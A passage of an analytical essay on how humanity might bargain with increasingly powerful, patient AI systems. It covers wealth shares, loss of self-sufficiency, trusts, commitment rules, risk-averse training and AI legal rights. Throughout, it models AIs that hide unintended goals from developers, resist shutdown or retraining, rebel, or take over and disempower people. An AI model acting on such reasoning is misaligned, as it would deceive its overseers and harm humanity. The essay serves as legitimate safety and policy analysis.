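None of this has happened yet. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts labour's share of US output at around 60%, where it has stayed for over a century. Economists who study the present economy are often optimistic about the next stage of automation. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that labour's share in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is above the level that would maximise wages, so more automation should raise wages while lowering that share. It attributes 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar result, assuming that AI substitutes for labour fairly well but not too well.

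These results are compatible with Restrepo's because they describe an economy that still needs workers. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that advanced robots and AI will end that need, and that nearly all income will then go to the owners of capital. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that most estimates show that firms can't easily replace workers with capital. Trammell and Patel accept those estimates as a description of the past and cite a review of 2,419 of them, but they claim that full automation would be a break with the past. Estimates from an economy where human labor still limits production can't test that claim.

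The remaining bottlenecks may even speed up their own removal. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models AI that learns from data generated by production. When the economy needs every kind of task, it does more of the tasks that AI is bad at, which helps workers at first. But doing those tasks also generates the data AI needs to learn them, and wages stagnate in the long run.

The best argument for lasting human wages is that customers may want a human. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They bid much more for a one-of-a-kind print if a person had made it. With 500 copies, bids for the human-made print fell a lot, while bids for the AI-made one didn't change. Imas thinks a doctor could similarly keep a well-paid job if patients wanted a person to deliver the diagnosis,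 even if AI did everything else. He added that the employment rate of Americans of prime working age is higher than at any time except a peak in 2000, despite two centuries of predictions that machines would end work.

This kind of work could support people's fallback, because they could keep selling it to one another without a deal with AI systems. But Patel pointed out that people would spend part of their income on goods from the machine economy, while machines would have no reason to buy coffee from a human barista. People would need some other income to pay for those goods. Trammell agreed with Patel that firms organised around fast AIs might avoid hiring people even where comparative advantage favoured hiring them, because one slow worker could slow the whole process.

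### How patient savers come to own more

If wages fell, people would depend more on their property. Patience matters here too, because patient owners save more. Suppose people and AIs live entirely on their wealth, earn the same return, and have logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of what they spend is worth the same to them. The best plan for each side is then to spend a fixed fraction of its wealth each year, equal to its discount rate. If the return is R, human wealth grows at R − r_H and AI wealth at R − r_A. The return cancels when we divide one by the other:

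human wealth / AI wealth = starting ratio × e^(−(r_H − r_A) × years)

If people discount the future at 5% a year and AI systems at 0.5%, the ratio of human to AI wealth falls by about 4.5% a year. If people start with 90% of all wealth, the ratio starts at 9 and reaches 1, or equal wealth, after ln(9) / 0.045, or about 49 years.

| Years | People's share of wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 25 | 74% |
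| 49 | 50% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 150 | 1% |

The gap between the two discount rates matters here, rather than their ratio, as in Rubinstein's model. If the AI side's rate fell from 0.5% to 0.05%, people's wealth would still take 44 years to lose its lead. People could have a much larger effect on the timing by saving more. If they discounted at 1% and the AI side stayed at 0.5%, their lead would last about 440 years.

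A falling share doesn't always make people poorer. With a return of 10%, their wealth would grow more than elevenfold in those 49 years, from 90 to about 1,030, while AI wealth would grow from 10 to the same amount. If food stayed cheap, people could live very well. With a return of 3%, they would spend more than they earned, and their wealth would shrink by 2% a year. Relative wealth matters most for things in fixed supply, such as land. Trammell and Patel estimate that at most about 5% of income goes to natural resources today, but they expect that share to approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels fill the world. People with 9% of all wealth might then afford only about 9% of the land.

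The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey predicted this effect in 1928. He wrote that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) proved a version of this. In its model, returns fall as capital accumulates, and in the only steady state they are just high enough to compensate the most patient household for waiting. That return is too low to make saving worthwhile for anyone else, so the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

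Mitra and Sorger (2013) show in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that the economy always reaches this division of ownership within a finite time if time runs continuously, but may not if time is divided into separate periods. Hayashi explains that if the return stays constant instead of falling, some households' wealth grows without limit while that of the others shrinks to zero or to subsistence level.

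Becker's households can't borrow. Mitra and Sorger report that when households can borrow, as in Truman Bewley's 1982 model, all but the most patient eventually consume nothing because they have already spent their future wages. Good credit protects impatient people in a single negotiation, but it also lets them give up more of their later income. Even impatient people who can't borrow eventually have only their wages left, and Restrepo and Barnett give reasons to worry about those wages.

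To accumulate wealth in this way, AIs must be able to own assets, which the law doesn't yet allow. Trammell and Patel similarly expect trusts and charitable foundations to hold a growing share of wealth, because their founders can instruct them to save almost everything. An AI that ran such a trust could follow those instructions for centuries without owning anything.

If AIs could own assets, they could come to hold much of the world's wealth even if the typical AI weren't patient. Suppose AIs start with 10% of all wealth and half of that belongs to AIs that discount at 5%, like people. The patient AIs would start with only 5% of all wealth but would own half of it after about 65 years. Imas thinks few people value accumulation for its own sake, and notes that rich industrialists have often spent their fortunes on things like libraries. Trammell replies that a few exceptions would be enough,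 and that such people haven't taken over the economy so far partly because their heirs or foundations spent the money.

The human side also starts out less secure than a 90% share suggests. By Trammell and Patel's figures, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% own no stock. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which will do little to produce what an automated economy needs. The part of the economy closed to ordinary investors is also growing. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Humanity as a whole could therefore have a large fallback while hundreds of millions of people had almost none.

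### Claims that depend on the state

A share certificate or a pension is worth only what a court or a government will enforce. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments protect their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, and AI systems did most of the policing and fighting, governments would need their citizens much less. The paper compares this with states that live off oil, which can often ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

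Welfare payments could replace lost wages, but they would make people more dependent on the government. The payments would improve humanity's fallback only if they continued after bargaining failed. If the AI side supplied most of the government's revenue, it could threaten to cut off the payments.

Governments might also find it harder to raise the money. Trammell and Patel point out that investors can avoid a tax by making their new investments in another country. Moving most of their capital this way takes more than a decade if it earns 5% a year, but if it earns 100%, an investor who starts with equal amounts in two countries can have twice as much in the low-tax one within a year.

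They are more hopeful about politics. They think that as long as democracy lasts, voters will find it easier to tax inherited capital than earned income, because fewer people will think its owners deserve it. They also suggest that ordinary people could keep some influence through their power to cause damage, even if nobody needed their work. Such threats might impress human elites, but they work less well against a very patient AI side.

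### Losing the ability to manage without AIs

People who had lost their wages and most of their property could still refuse a bad deal if they were able to produce their own food and energy. Kulveit and colleagues describe several ways people could lose this ability without anyone attacking them. AIs might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. As people's share of spending fell, suppliers might stop making the goods that only people need. People may also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call *anticipatory disinvestment*. A young woman who expects robots to run the farms in ten years has little reason to train as a farmer now, so the number of farmers could fall well before the robots arrive.

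Institutions would decay in a similar way. A country that gets its food through AI-run logistics still has its fields, but it may have lost the seed merchants, mechanics and wholesalers who must work together to bring in a harvest. It could rebuild this network, but if that took two years and the country had three months' food in store, the fields would be of little use as a fallback.

Markets don't reward people for keeping humanity's fallback from shrinking. Suppose that keeping human farms running costs 3 a year more than buying food from AIs, and adds 10 to the human fallback. With an AI bargaining weight of 0.9, the farms raise what people get in a deal by 9, so people as a whole gain 6 by keeping them. But that gain is spread over everyone, while each farmer bears all of her own extra cost, so she will close unless someone pays her to continue.

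Humanity's fallback could shrink without this showing up in income figures. In what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people remain rich, and may even get richer, while they lose influence over the economy. Their income would come from deals still in force, so it would be a poor guide to how they would live if those deals ended. *Absolute disempowerment*, where people struggle to meet basic needs, might not begin until the deals ended.

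The argument is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues support it with historical comparisons rather than measurements of skills or supply chains that people have already lost to AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios in general for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled for a generation, people would have more reason to keep their skills and time to recover some they had lost.

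### Why an expected decline hurts at once

People can lose out before their fallback shrinks if both sides expect it to. Suppose the total is 100, the AI side's fallback is 20, the human fallback is 30 and the AI side has a bargaining weight of 0.9. The surplus is 50, so the AI side gets 20 + 45 = 65 and people get 35. Now suppose both sides know that the human fallback will fall to 25 next year. The surplus will then be 55, so the AI side could get 20 + 49.5 = 69.5 by waiting.

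If we ignore what each side earns in the meantime, the AI side prefers to wait at any discount rate below about 7%, because 69.5 in a year is then worth more to it than 65 today. To get a deal today, people have to offer it as much as it would gain by waiting.

| AI side's discount rate | AI payoff today | Human payoff today |
|---|---|---|
| 7% or more | 65.0 | 35.0 |
| 5% | 66.2 | 33.8 |
| 3% | 67.5 | 32.5 |
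| 0.5% | 69.2 | 30.8 |

At 0.5%, people lose 4.2 today because of a decline that hasn't happened yet. They will still prefer to sign, since waiting would give them 30.5 in a year, worth only about 29 now at a 5% discount rate. Patience strengthens the AI side here even though its bargaining weight hasn't changed.

If the AI side would get only its fallback of 20 when talks collapse, a breakdown risk of about 8% a year is enough to stop an AI with a 0.5% discount rate from waiting.

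People also have some protection if they can leave for good while their fallback is still intact. Suppose their fallback is worth 30 now but would fall to 20 next year if they stayed. The AI side could then expect 74 by waiting, so it would offer people only about 26 today. They would refuse, because they could secure 30 by leaving now, and the AI side would be left with 20. It would therefore do better to offer them 30. This works only if leaving stops the decline, for instance because people would go back to running their own farms. If their fallback would shrink whether they left or not, leaving now would be worth less than 30.

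### Renegotiation under decline

Most deals don't last forever, and each renewal starts from the fallbacks at that time. Suppose people and the AI side divide 100 every year, the AI side's fallback stays at 20, and the human fallback falls by 5 a year from 30 to zero. If each year's terms depend only on that year's fallbacks, people get 35 in the first year, then 30.5, 26, 21.5, 17, 12.5 and finally 8. They lose 4.5 at each renewal although the joint output hasn't changed and nobody has broken a contract.

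Growth could make up for this, but it would have to be very fast. At this weight, the total would have to grow by 45 in a single year to offset a fall of 5 in the human fallback.

The deal itself may cause the decline. If people would have kept a fallback of 30 by staying self-sufficient, but lose 5 of it for each year that AIs feed them, the deal leaves them better off only in the first two years. In the third, they get 26, less than the 30 they would have had without the deal, but they will sign again because their fallback has dropped to 20.

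An AI side that expected to renegotiate would also have a reason to speed up the decline. With a weight of 0.9, it would gain 0.9 a year from each unit that people permanently lost from their fallback. It would pay up to 18 to cause each unit of loss at a discount rate of 5%, and up to 180 at 0.5%. It could spend the money legally, for example by selling food below cost until human farms closed.

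A contract that fixed the terms for all seven years would remove this incentive while it lasted. But an AI side that foresaw the decline wouldn't agree to give people 35 a year. If we ignore discounting, it would offer 21.5, the average of what they would get from yearly renewals. People would get less at first and more later than under yearly renewals, and they could plan on a fixed amount. But by the seventh year, the AI side would be giving 21.5 to people who would accept 8, and it would keep to the contract only if something could still force it to.

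## What could hold up humanity's fallback

A contract that outlasts people's bargaining strength needs someone to enforce it. People can prepare for the day when nobody does by keeping their fallback high, or by raising their bargaining weight so that they lose less at each renewal. They can also try to change what the AI side wants, or give it reasons of its own to keep old promises. Each remedy acts on a different part of the payoff formula:

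human payoff = d_H + (1 − a) × (S − d_A − d_H)

Most of them also cost something every year, including the years when the deal is going well.

### Spare capacity

The most direct way to raise d_H is to keep farms, power plants and computers that people can run without the AI side. Computers are needed because harvests and electricity grids now depend on software, so a tractor that won't start without an AI company's servers, for example, is no use as a fallback.

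Suppose people and the AI side are bargaining over how to divide 100 a year. If the talks fail, the AI side gets 20 and people get 10. People can raise their fallback in steps, starting with the cheapest. Keeping up their own supply of staple food costs 2 a year and adds 8 to their fallback. Energy costs another 4 and adds 8, computing costs another 5 and adds 6, and making everything else themselves costs another 9 and adds 6. People pay these costs before they bargain, so the AI side bears none of them.

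| What people can supply themselves | Yearly cost | d_H | Human payoff after cost, a = 0.5 | Human payoff after cost, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 | 10 | 45.0 | 17.0 |
| Food | 2 | 18 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
| Food and energy | 6 | 26 | 47.0 | 25.4 |
| Food, energy and computing | 11 | 32 | 45.0 | 25.8 |
| Everything | 20 | 38 | 39.0 | 22.2 |

A step is worth taking if each unit of fallback it adds costs less than *a*. Computing costs about 0.83 per unit, which is too much at equal weights but just worthwhile when *a* is 0.9. The best reserve against the more patient AI side raises what people keep by about half, from 17 to 25.8. The last step to full self-sufficiency costs 1.5 per unit, which better terms alone can never justify. People who dislike risk or expect the talks to fail might still want it.

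This would most likely fail because a government closed the reserve in a good year. Closing all three parts would save 11 immediately, but people would lose 19.8 when the terms were next renegotiated, and by then a different minister might be in office. The AI side could encourage the closure by selling food and power cheaply.

People also need to keep at least part of the reserve running, because income that would start only after the talks failed counts for much less in the bargain. They must be able to defend the reserve too. If the AI side could seize a data centre worth 6 to each side, the 6 would move from d_H to d_A, and people's payoff would fall by 6 whatever the weights.

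### Trusts that nobody can spend

Spare capacity doesn't stop people from slowly losing ownership to more patient savers. In the last section's example, that loss cut people's share of all wealth from 90% to 9% in a century. A trust could save on people's behalf. If people put half of their wealth into trusts that paid out only 0.5% a year, the same rate at which the AIs spent, they would still own about 82% of all wealth after a century, even if they kept spending 5% of the other half each year.

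The people alive at the start would bear the cost of the trusts, with their spending falling by 45% in the first year. At a 5% return, it would be about 51 years before the trusts paid out as much as people could have spent from the same wealth without them. Voters who need the money sooner will want to open the trusts, and they can get much the same result by borrowing against future payouts. The trusts therefore have to prevent lenders from claiming the payouts as well as beneficiaries from selling the assets.

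What the trusts own matters as much as how slowly they spend. Shares in AI-run companies pay dividends only while the AI side cooperates, so that income is part of the surplus from cooperation. Farmland, wells and power plants that people can operate would keep supplying them if the talks failed. Even then, the trusts' ownership would depend on a court or police force that still recognised their title.

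### Slower offers, larger groups and patient agents

A law could raise people's bargaining weight by making both sides wait a day before any counteroffer. That would remove the AI side's advantage in speed but not in patience. A longer wait for the AI side alone could counter both advantages. If an AI side ten times as patient as people had to wait five days for each day people waited, people would get a third of the surplus.

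In Rubinstein's model the rule causes no delay, because the two sides agree at once. Real negotiators take longer. The language models in Liang and Xu's experiment took three rounds on average, so the rule would have delayed their deals by about two days, which is a nuisance in ordinary trade. An AI side could also avoid the rule by hinting at its terms through an intermediary before making a formal offer, or by taking its business to a country without the rule.

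Joint bargaining prevents people from undercutting one another. In the earlier example with three site owners and two AIs, the owners got 15 in total when they competed, and 50 when they sold one site and kept two off the market. An equal split of the 50 gives each owner 16.7. But the AI that lost the bidding would still pay up to 40 for a site, so the two owners with idle sites would be tempted to sell to it privately. If the AIs expect that, neither will bid 40 to begin with.

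Patience helps people here, just as it helped AIs collude. Under Keppo and colleagues' formula for equal sellers, people who discount the future at 5% could hold together a group of about 21 without outside help. A larger group would need a law against selling separately, but competition law today often forbids sellers from agreeing on prices at all. Other human buyers would also pay the higher prices.

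People could also have a software agent bargain for them, with instructions to use the AI side's own discount rate of 0.5%. Language models seem able to follow such instructions. If the AI side believed that the agent would stick to them, people would get half of the surplus instead of 9%. In the land case, that is 25 billion dollars instead of 4.5 billion. Landowners who discount at 5% would be better off waiting up to 34 years for the larger sum than taking the smaller one now.

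The AI side has good reason to doubt the landowners' instruction to their agent, since the landowners can dismiss the agent as soon as they run short of money. A strike fund that paid their bills during the talks would make the instruction more convincing. So would a contract that barred them from replacing the agent until the talks ended, though they would then be stuck with it if it misjudged the other side.

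### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Researchers interested in how AIs might bargain have discussed a rule that puts a price on greed without ruling out every imperfect deal. The responder decides what a fair deal would be. If the other side makes a final offer that takes more than its fair gain, the responder accepts with a probability just below

other side's fair gain / other side's gain from its offer

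In the published example, a fair deal would leave each side 10 better off than no deal. The proposer instead offers a deal that gives itself 15 and the responder 4, and the responder accepts with probability just under 2/3. Two thirds of 15 is 10, so the proposer gains slightly less on average from the greedy offer than from a fair one.

A flat refusal would deter greed more strongly, but it would also prevent deals between sides that honestly disagree about what is fair. Under this rule, a small disagreement rarely prevents a deal. If the proposer asked for 11 instead of 10, the responder would still accept about 91% of the time.

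The rule works only if the responder has committed to it. Once the proposer makes a final offer of 4, refusing means getting nothing, so a responder who can still choose will accept. A proposer who foresees this will offer 4 or less. Without commitment, the threat to refuse is the kind of bluff that Rubinstein's equilibrium rules out. People who want to use the rule therefore have to let something else decide for them, such as a program that draws a random number and whose code the other side can inspect beforehand.

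A refusal also has to be final. A proposer who could make the same offer three times, with a 2/3 chance of success each time, would succeed 96% of the time. But if the rule fails to deter low offers, final refusals leave people worse off. Suppose people consider an even split of the 50 billion in the land case fair, and the AI side offers them 4.5 billion anyway. If they follow the rule and accept with a probability of 55%, they get about 2.5 billion on average, instead of the 4.5 billion they would get by always accepting.

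An AI could also lie about how much it would gain from a deal. If it would gain 15 but convinced people that it would gain only 10, they would accept 4 every time. Deals over money that both sides can count are safer in this respect than deals over things only the AI values.

It seems that someone who can commit to refusing unfair offers might as well commit to refusing fair ones too, and hold out for 16 out of 20. Defenders of the rule answer that an opponent who reasons the same way will also hold out, leaving both with nothing. That answer has some force when both sides reason alike, but an AI may reason differently from people and may expect them to give in first.

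### When both sides have committed

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), published by the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, describes what can happen when both sides can make binding commitments. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, want the same resource. Before they bargain, each can commit to a procedure, or to limits on the procedure it will choose later. They then report their demands and what they will do if the demands clash. If Alice has committed to demanding 50% and Bob to demanding 70%, they reach no deal, and each carries out its fallback policy, which might be to leave the resource alone or to fight over it.

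Game theorists usually assume that the two sides' choices will form an equilibrium, in which each is a best response to the other. DiGiovanni drops that assumption, because the AIs may have wrong beliefs about each other's commitments when they make their own. They can reduce the danger this creates with conditional commitments. For example, Alice could demand everything if she can prove that Bob's program would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. She could also refuse to look at Bob's commitments for a while, so that he gains nothing by committing early to a high demand, though Bob might also be refusing to look at hers.

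If both sides follow the refusal rule but disagree about what is fair, they can lose much of the surplus. Suppose people think a surplus of 50 should be split evenly, and the AI side thinks it should get 45. People accept the AI side's proposal 56% of the time, and the AI side accepts theirs 20% of the time. On average, the two sides lose 44% of the surplus when the AI side proposes and 80% when people propose, even though the rule is designed to protect fair deals.

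The model is qualitative, so it can't show how often such clashes would occur. It also leaves out private information, reputations and the choices of human developers, and it allows only commitments that the other side fully believes. That last condition suits programs that can inspect each other, and DiGiovanni expects AIs to be able to make commitments that people can't. People would have to commit through software of their own, and they would need a fallback good enough to survive on if the demands clashed. The AIs might develop software that keeps a demand separate from a conditional offer to renegotiate, so that a clash leads to a compromise instead of a fight.

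### Making AIs cautious about resources

Developers might also be able to change how an AI values what it could win. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AIs to care less about each extra dollar or unit of computing power the more they already have. Such an AI would choose a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100. The training is meant as insurance in case an AI has goals its developers never intended.

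If an AI with such goals were risk-neutral and had an even chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep the peace. The proposal gives the AI this utility function instead, where w is its wealth in dollars:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The AI's utility never exceeds 1, however much it wins. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success is therefore worth at most 0.5 to the AI, the same as getting about $69 for certain. This lowers the AI side's fallback in the payoff formula from half of everything to about $69.

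An AI that doubts people's word will want more than that. Suppose it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay. It then prefers to cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which holds once the offer x reaches about $394. If it put the chance of payment at 90%, $81 would be enough. At 50% or below, no offer would be. The condition for any deal is that payment must seem more likely to the AI than a successful rebellion.

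*Risk-Averse AIs* converts the $394 into a wage of about 10 cents a day for an AI that discounts at 10% a year. A more patient AI would accept less. At a discount rate of 0.5%, a steady half a cent a day would be worth $394 to it. An AI that faced a replacement hazard of 100% a year and didn't care about its successor would want about a dollar a day. These sums are so small that developers could pay many times more in case they had misjudged the AI, and could build a record of paying that would make later offers more believable.

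Hedge funds already design bonuses so that traders who are cautious with their own money will take risks with the fund's money. Developers could pay risk-averse AIs in a similar way, and could also pay them to reveal that their goals differ from the ones developers intended. Suppose a safety task would lower an AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. By the proposal's figures, a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return for doing the task, while the risk-averse AI it describes would want $1.99.

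The argument has an obvious gap, because it relies on training to give AIs the right attitude to risk when the same training failed to give them the right goals. *Risk-Averse AIs* answers that caution is easier to reward accurately than good values, since developers can check whether a model chose the safe $40, and that it is a broader target, since a wide range of attitudes to risk would work. With a ten-thousandth of the risk aversion, the necessary offer would be about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which is still less than a very capable AI's work might be worth. This is a reasonable case for experiments, but the proposal is still at the stage of recommending that companies measure how risk-averse their current models are.

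Training could also make an AI too risk averse. Such an AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than work for a 51% chance of $394. Training for caution might also have side effects, since a model that learns to act timidly in one setting may pick up other traits of timid characters. Outsiders could bribe an AI that accepts such small payments, although it would have to trust them more than its developer, and their offer might be a test. The AI also has reason to doubt a real offer from its developer, because developers control nearly everything an AI sees and have often made fake offers in experiments.

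None of this restrains an AI that is almost certain to win, because people can't convince it that they are more likely to pay than it is to win. The proposal tries to address this by making deals earlier, with AIs that could still lose, and having those AIs help align stronger ones.

### Contracts that give AIs something to lose

An AI that receives small payments is still its owner's property. *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes going further by giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Its argument starts from a game in which people and a roughly human-level AI with its own goals each choose whether to attack. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, while the AI attacks by permanently disempowering people.

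| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

These payoffs form the prisoner's dilemma mentioned earlier, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. Salib and Goldstein argue that today's law makes this worse, because a company that owns an AI with the wrong goals has a strong incentive to replace it, and the police would back the company if the AI resisted.

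Courts can enforce ordinary bargains between people and AIs. A company might sell an AI some computing time in return for a vaccine, for example, and both would benefit. The AI also needs property rights so that nobody can confiscate what it earns, and the right to sue so that nobody can extract better terms by threatening to damage it. A promise not to attack wouldn't help, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A right not to be shut down wouldn't help much either, because it benefits the AI only at people's expense, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it.

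In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. Peace is then the best outcome for both, but it isn't the only stable one, because people who expect an attack still do better by attacking too. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if each trusts the others to stay at their posts. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights early, before AIs are dangerous, would help build that trust, because people would be giving up profits they could have kept.

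The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally only raise the number of trades required, but with enough discounting no number is sufficient. The table shows the present value of trading forever when each trade is worth 3.

| Who is trading | One trade a week | One trade a day |
|---|---|---|
| People who discount at 5% | about 3,200 | about 22,400 |
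| AI that discounts at 0.5% | about 31,300 | about 219,000 |
| The same AI, facing replacement by an unrelated successor at 100% a year | about 160 | about 1,100 |

The payoffs are illustrative, but other payoffs would produce the same pattern. With weekly trades, people would be the side tempted to attack for 5,000. The patient AI would not attack at either pace, while the AI that expected to be replaced would attack at both. Rights therefore work best with AIs that have a long future to protect, which are also the AIs that bargain hardest. A developer that wanted an AI to value its contracts would have to let the AI, or someone the AI cared about, survive long enough to benefit from them.

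The gains from trade also have to continue. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, but accept that it protects people only if the AI is short of something people don't need. An AI short of chips might pay people to look after its servers, but one short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

### Whether rights would make AIs too strong

An AI that can earn money can buy weapons, political influence or a better version of itself. With each purchase, the 5,000 it could win by attacking might grow and the harm people could do in return might shrink. Salib and Goldstein take this worry seriously, though they think it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. People can control weak AIs whether or not those AIs have rights, and an overwhelmingly strong AI would have no reason to respect an agreement. In their model, rights matter for the AIs in between,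 which would otherwise attack at once. Such an AI might hold off attacking only until it has earned enough to win.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence, and it could require them to report how they use their computing power. Fines would reflect how much a violation helped the AI gain uncontrollable power, even if the violation had harmed nobody yet. These duties depend on the rights, because a court can't fine an AI that owns nothing. They would also withhold the rights to privacy, self-improvement and unlimited copying.

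People could also make an attack worse for an AI, for instance with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after a takeover. That would hurt the AI far more than it would hurt people, as a threat against a patient opponent must. The system would also have to trigger automatically, because the AI might doubt that people would choose to use it.

### A stake in the existing order

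Patel makes a related argument from self-interest. Once AIs outcompete people economically, he argues, people will keep their property only if laws and contracts survive, so AIs need reasons to support those laws and contracts. People start with most of the capital and computing power, and early AIs will still need their physical labour. AI-run firms could build their own economy in a desert, but they would grow faster by leasing existing factories, and any that went off alone would fall behind those that stayed.

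On one view, AIs that support humans would be like taxpayers who support the old. An American with a six-figure income gives up roughly a fifth of it to retired people, most of whom they will never meet. They pay because breaking the law or emigrating would be worse, but they might leave if the rate were 99%. By the same reasoning, people could tax AIs for a long time if they kept the rate moderate and treated the AIs decently.

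An AI will pay only up to what it would lose by leaving, and that amount falls as it builds its own factories. Retired people also vote, and governments listen to them partly because their working children would object to seeing them robbed. Critics of Patel's argument say that groups that lost their economic power, such as Europe's aristocracy, have rarely kept their political power. His proposal would support humanity's fallback only while human voters still controlled the government that collected the tax.

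### Trading with AIs that have the wrong goals

At present, an AI with goals its developers dislike does best to hide them, because the developers will retrain it or shut it down if they find out. Some safety researchers want to give it the option of a deal. In their mildest example, a chatbot that enjoys swearing might agree to warn its developers whenever it was at risk of swearing in its work, in return for a blog where it could swear at willing readers.

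In a more serious example, an AI has a 20% chance of taking over the world and a 10% chance of destroying it in the attempt. It offers to give up the attempt for a quarter of the total. The payoff formula gives the same split at equal weights. If people keep everything when the attempt fails without destroying the world, their fallback is 70 out of 100 and the AI's is 20. Dividing the surplus of 10 equally gives people 75 and the AI 25.

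Suppose better security cuts the AI's chance of success to 5% and leaves the risk of destruction at 10%. The fallbacks become 85 for humans and 5 for the AI, and people get 90. If the AI side had a weight of 0.9, people would go from 71 to 86, also a gain of 15. Security raises people's payoff by the same amount however patient the AI is, because each point it takes from the AI's fallback is added to the human fallback. Few other remedies do that. Security also gives AI companies a commercial reason to invest in safety.

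The obstacles are mostly practical. If an AI admits its plans, people can use that information to stop it without paying. One proposal is a sealed negotiation in which a trusted delegate for each side studies the private information, announces only the terms, and is then erased. Companies could also publish promises never to use such talks as a trap and build a record of keeping them, or have independent trustees hold the payments. No one has yet shown that an AI would trust these arrangements.

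Paying AIs to give up dangerous plans could also encourage them to form such plans. If developers keep producing AIs with the wrong goals, each can ask for a share, and four deals on the original terms would leave people with less than a third of what they started with. Deals also do little for people who are already weak. An AI that was 99.9% sure of victory might offer them 0.05% of the universe to avoid the remaining risk, and they would be right to accept, though it would not be a good outcome.

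### The objection that AIs would end up owning everything

Most of these proposals let AIs acquire resources, and critics of AI rights doubt that people could then keep much for long. A human workforce grows slowly, whereas an AI company can make more workers whenever it has the chips to run them, including workers designed for any job people still hold. The critics expect wages to fall too low to live on and AIs to buy whatever people have left. They conclude that general property rights would protect people for a few decades but eventually ruin them.

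A co-author of the rights proposal has replied that there are no guarantees, and that AIs may come to own almost all property. But he argues that comparative advantage could keep trade useful for much longer than most people assume. People would also go on trading with one another. South Korea grew rich by trading with much richer countries, and its gains spread to workers who exported nothing. If total wealth grows enough, even a tiny human share could make everyone wealthy by today's standards.

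The reply is convincing for medicines and manufactured goods, but weaker for things in limited supply, such as land. South Koreans also kept their own country, and American workers couldn't multiply at will and move into it. People who sold their farmland to AIs while getting rich from trade with them would have a high income but a low fallback.

A critic in the same exchange suggested keeping the rights but limiting them to the first AIs and capping their wealth. *AI Rights for Human Safety* recommends a ban on unlimited copying, which would partly achieve the same thing. The law could also let AIs own factories and chips but not farmland or the power plants that supply towns, much as some countries stop foreigners from buying agricultural land. AIs might get around this by leasing the land or paying people to own it on their behalf. A lease would at least expire, and if the talks failed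 after that, people could plant the fields again.
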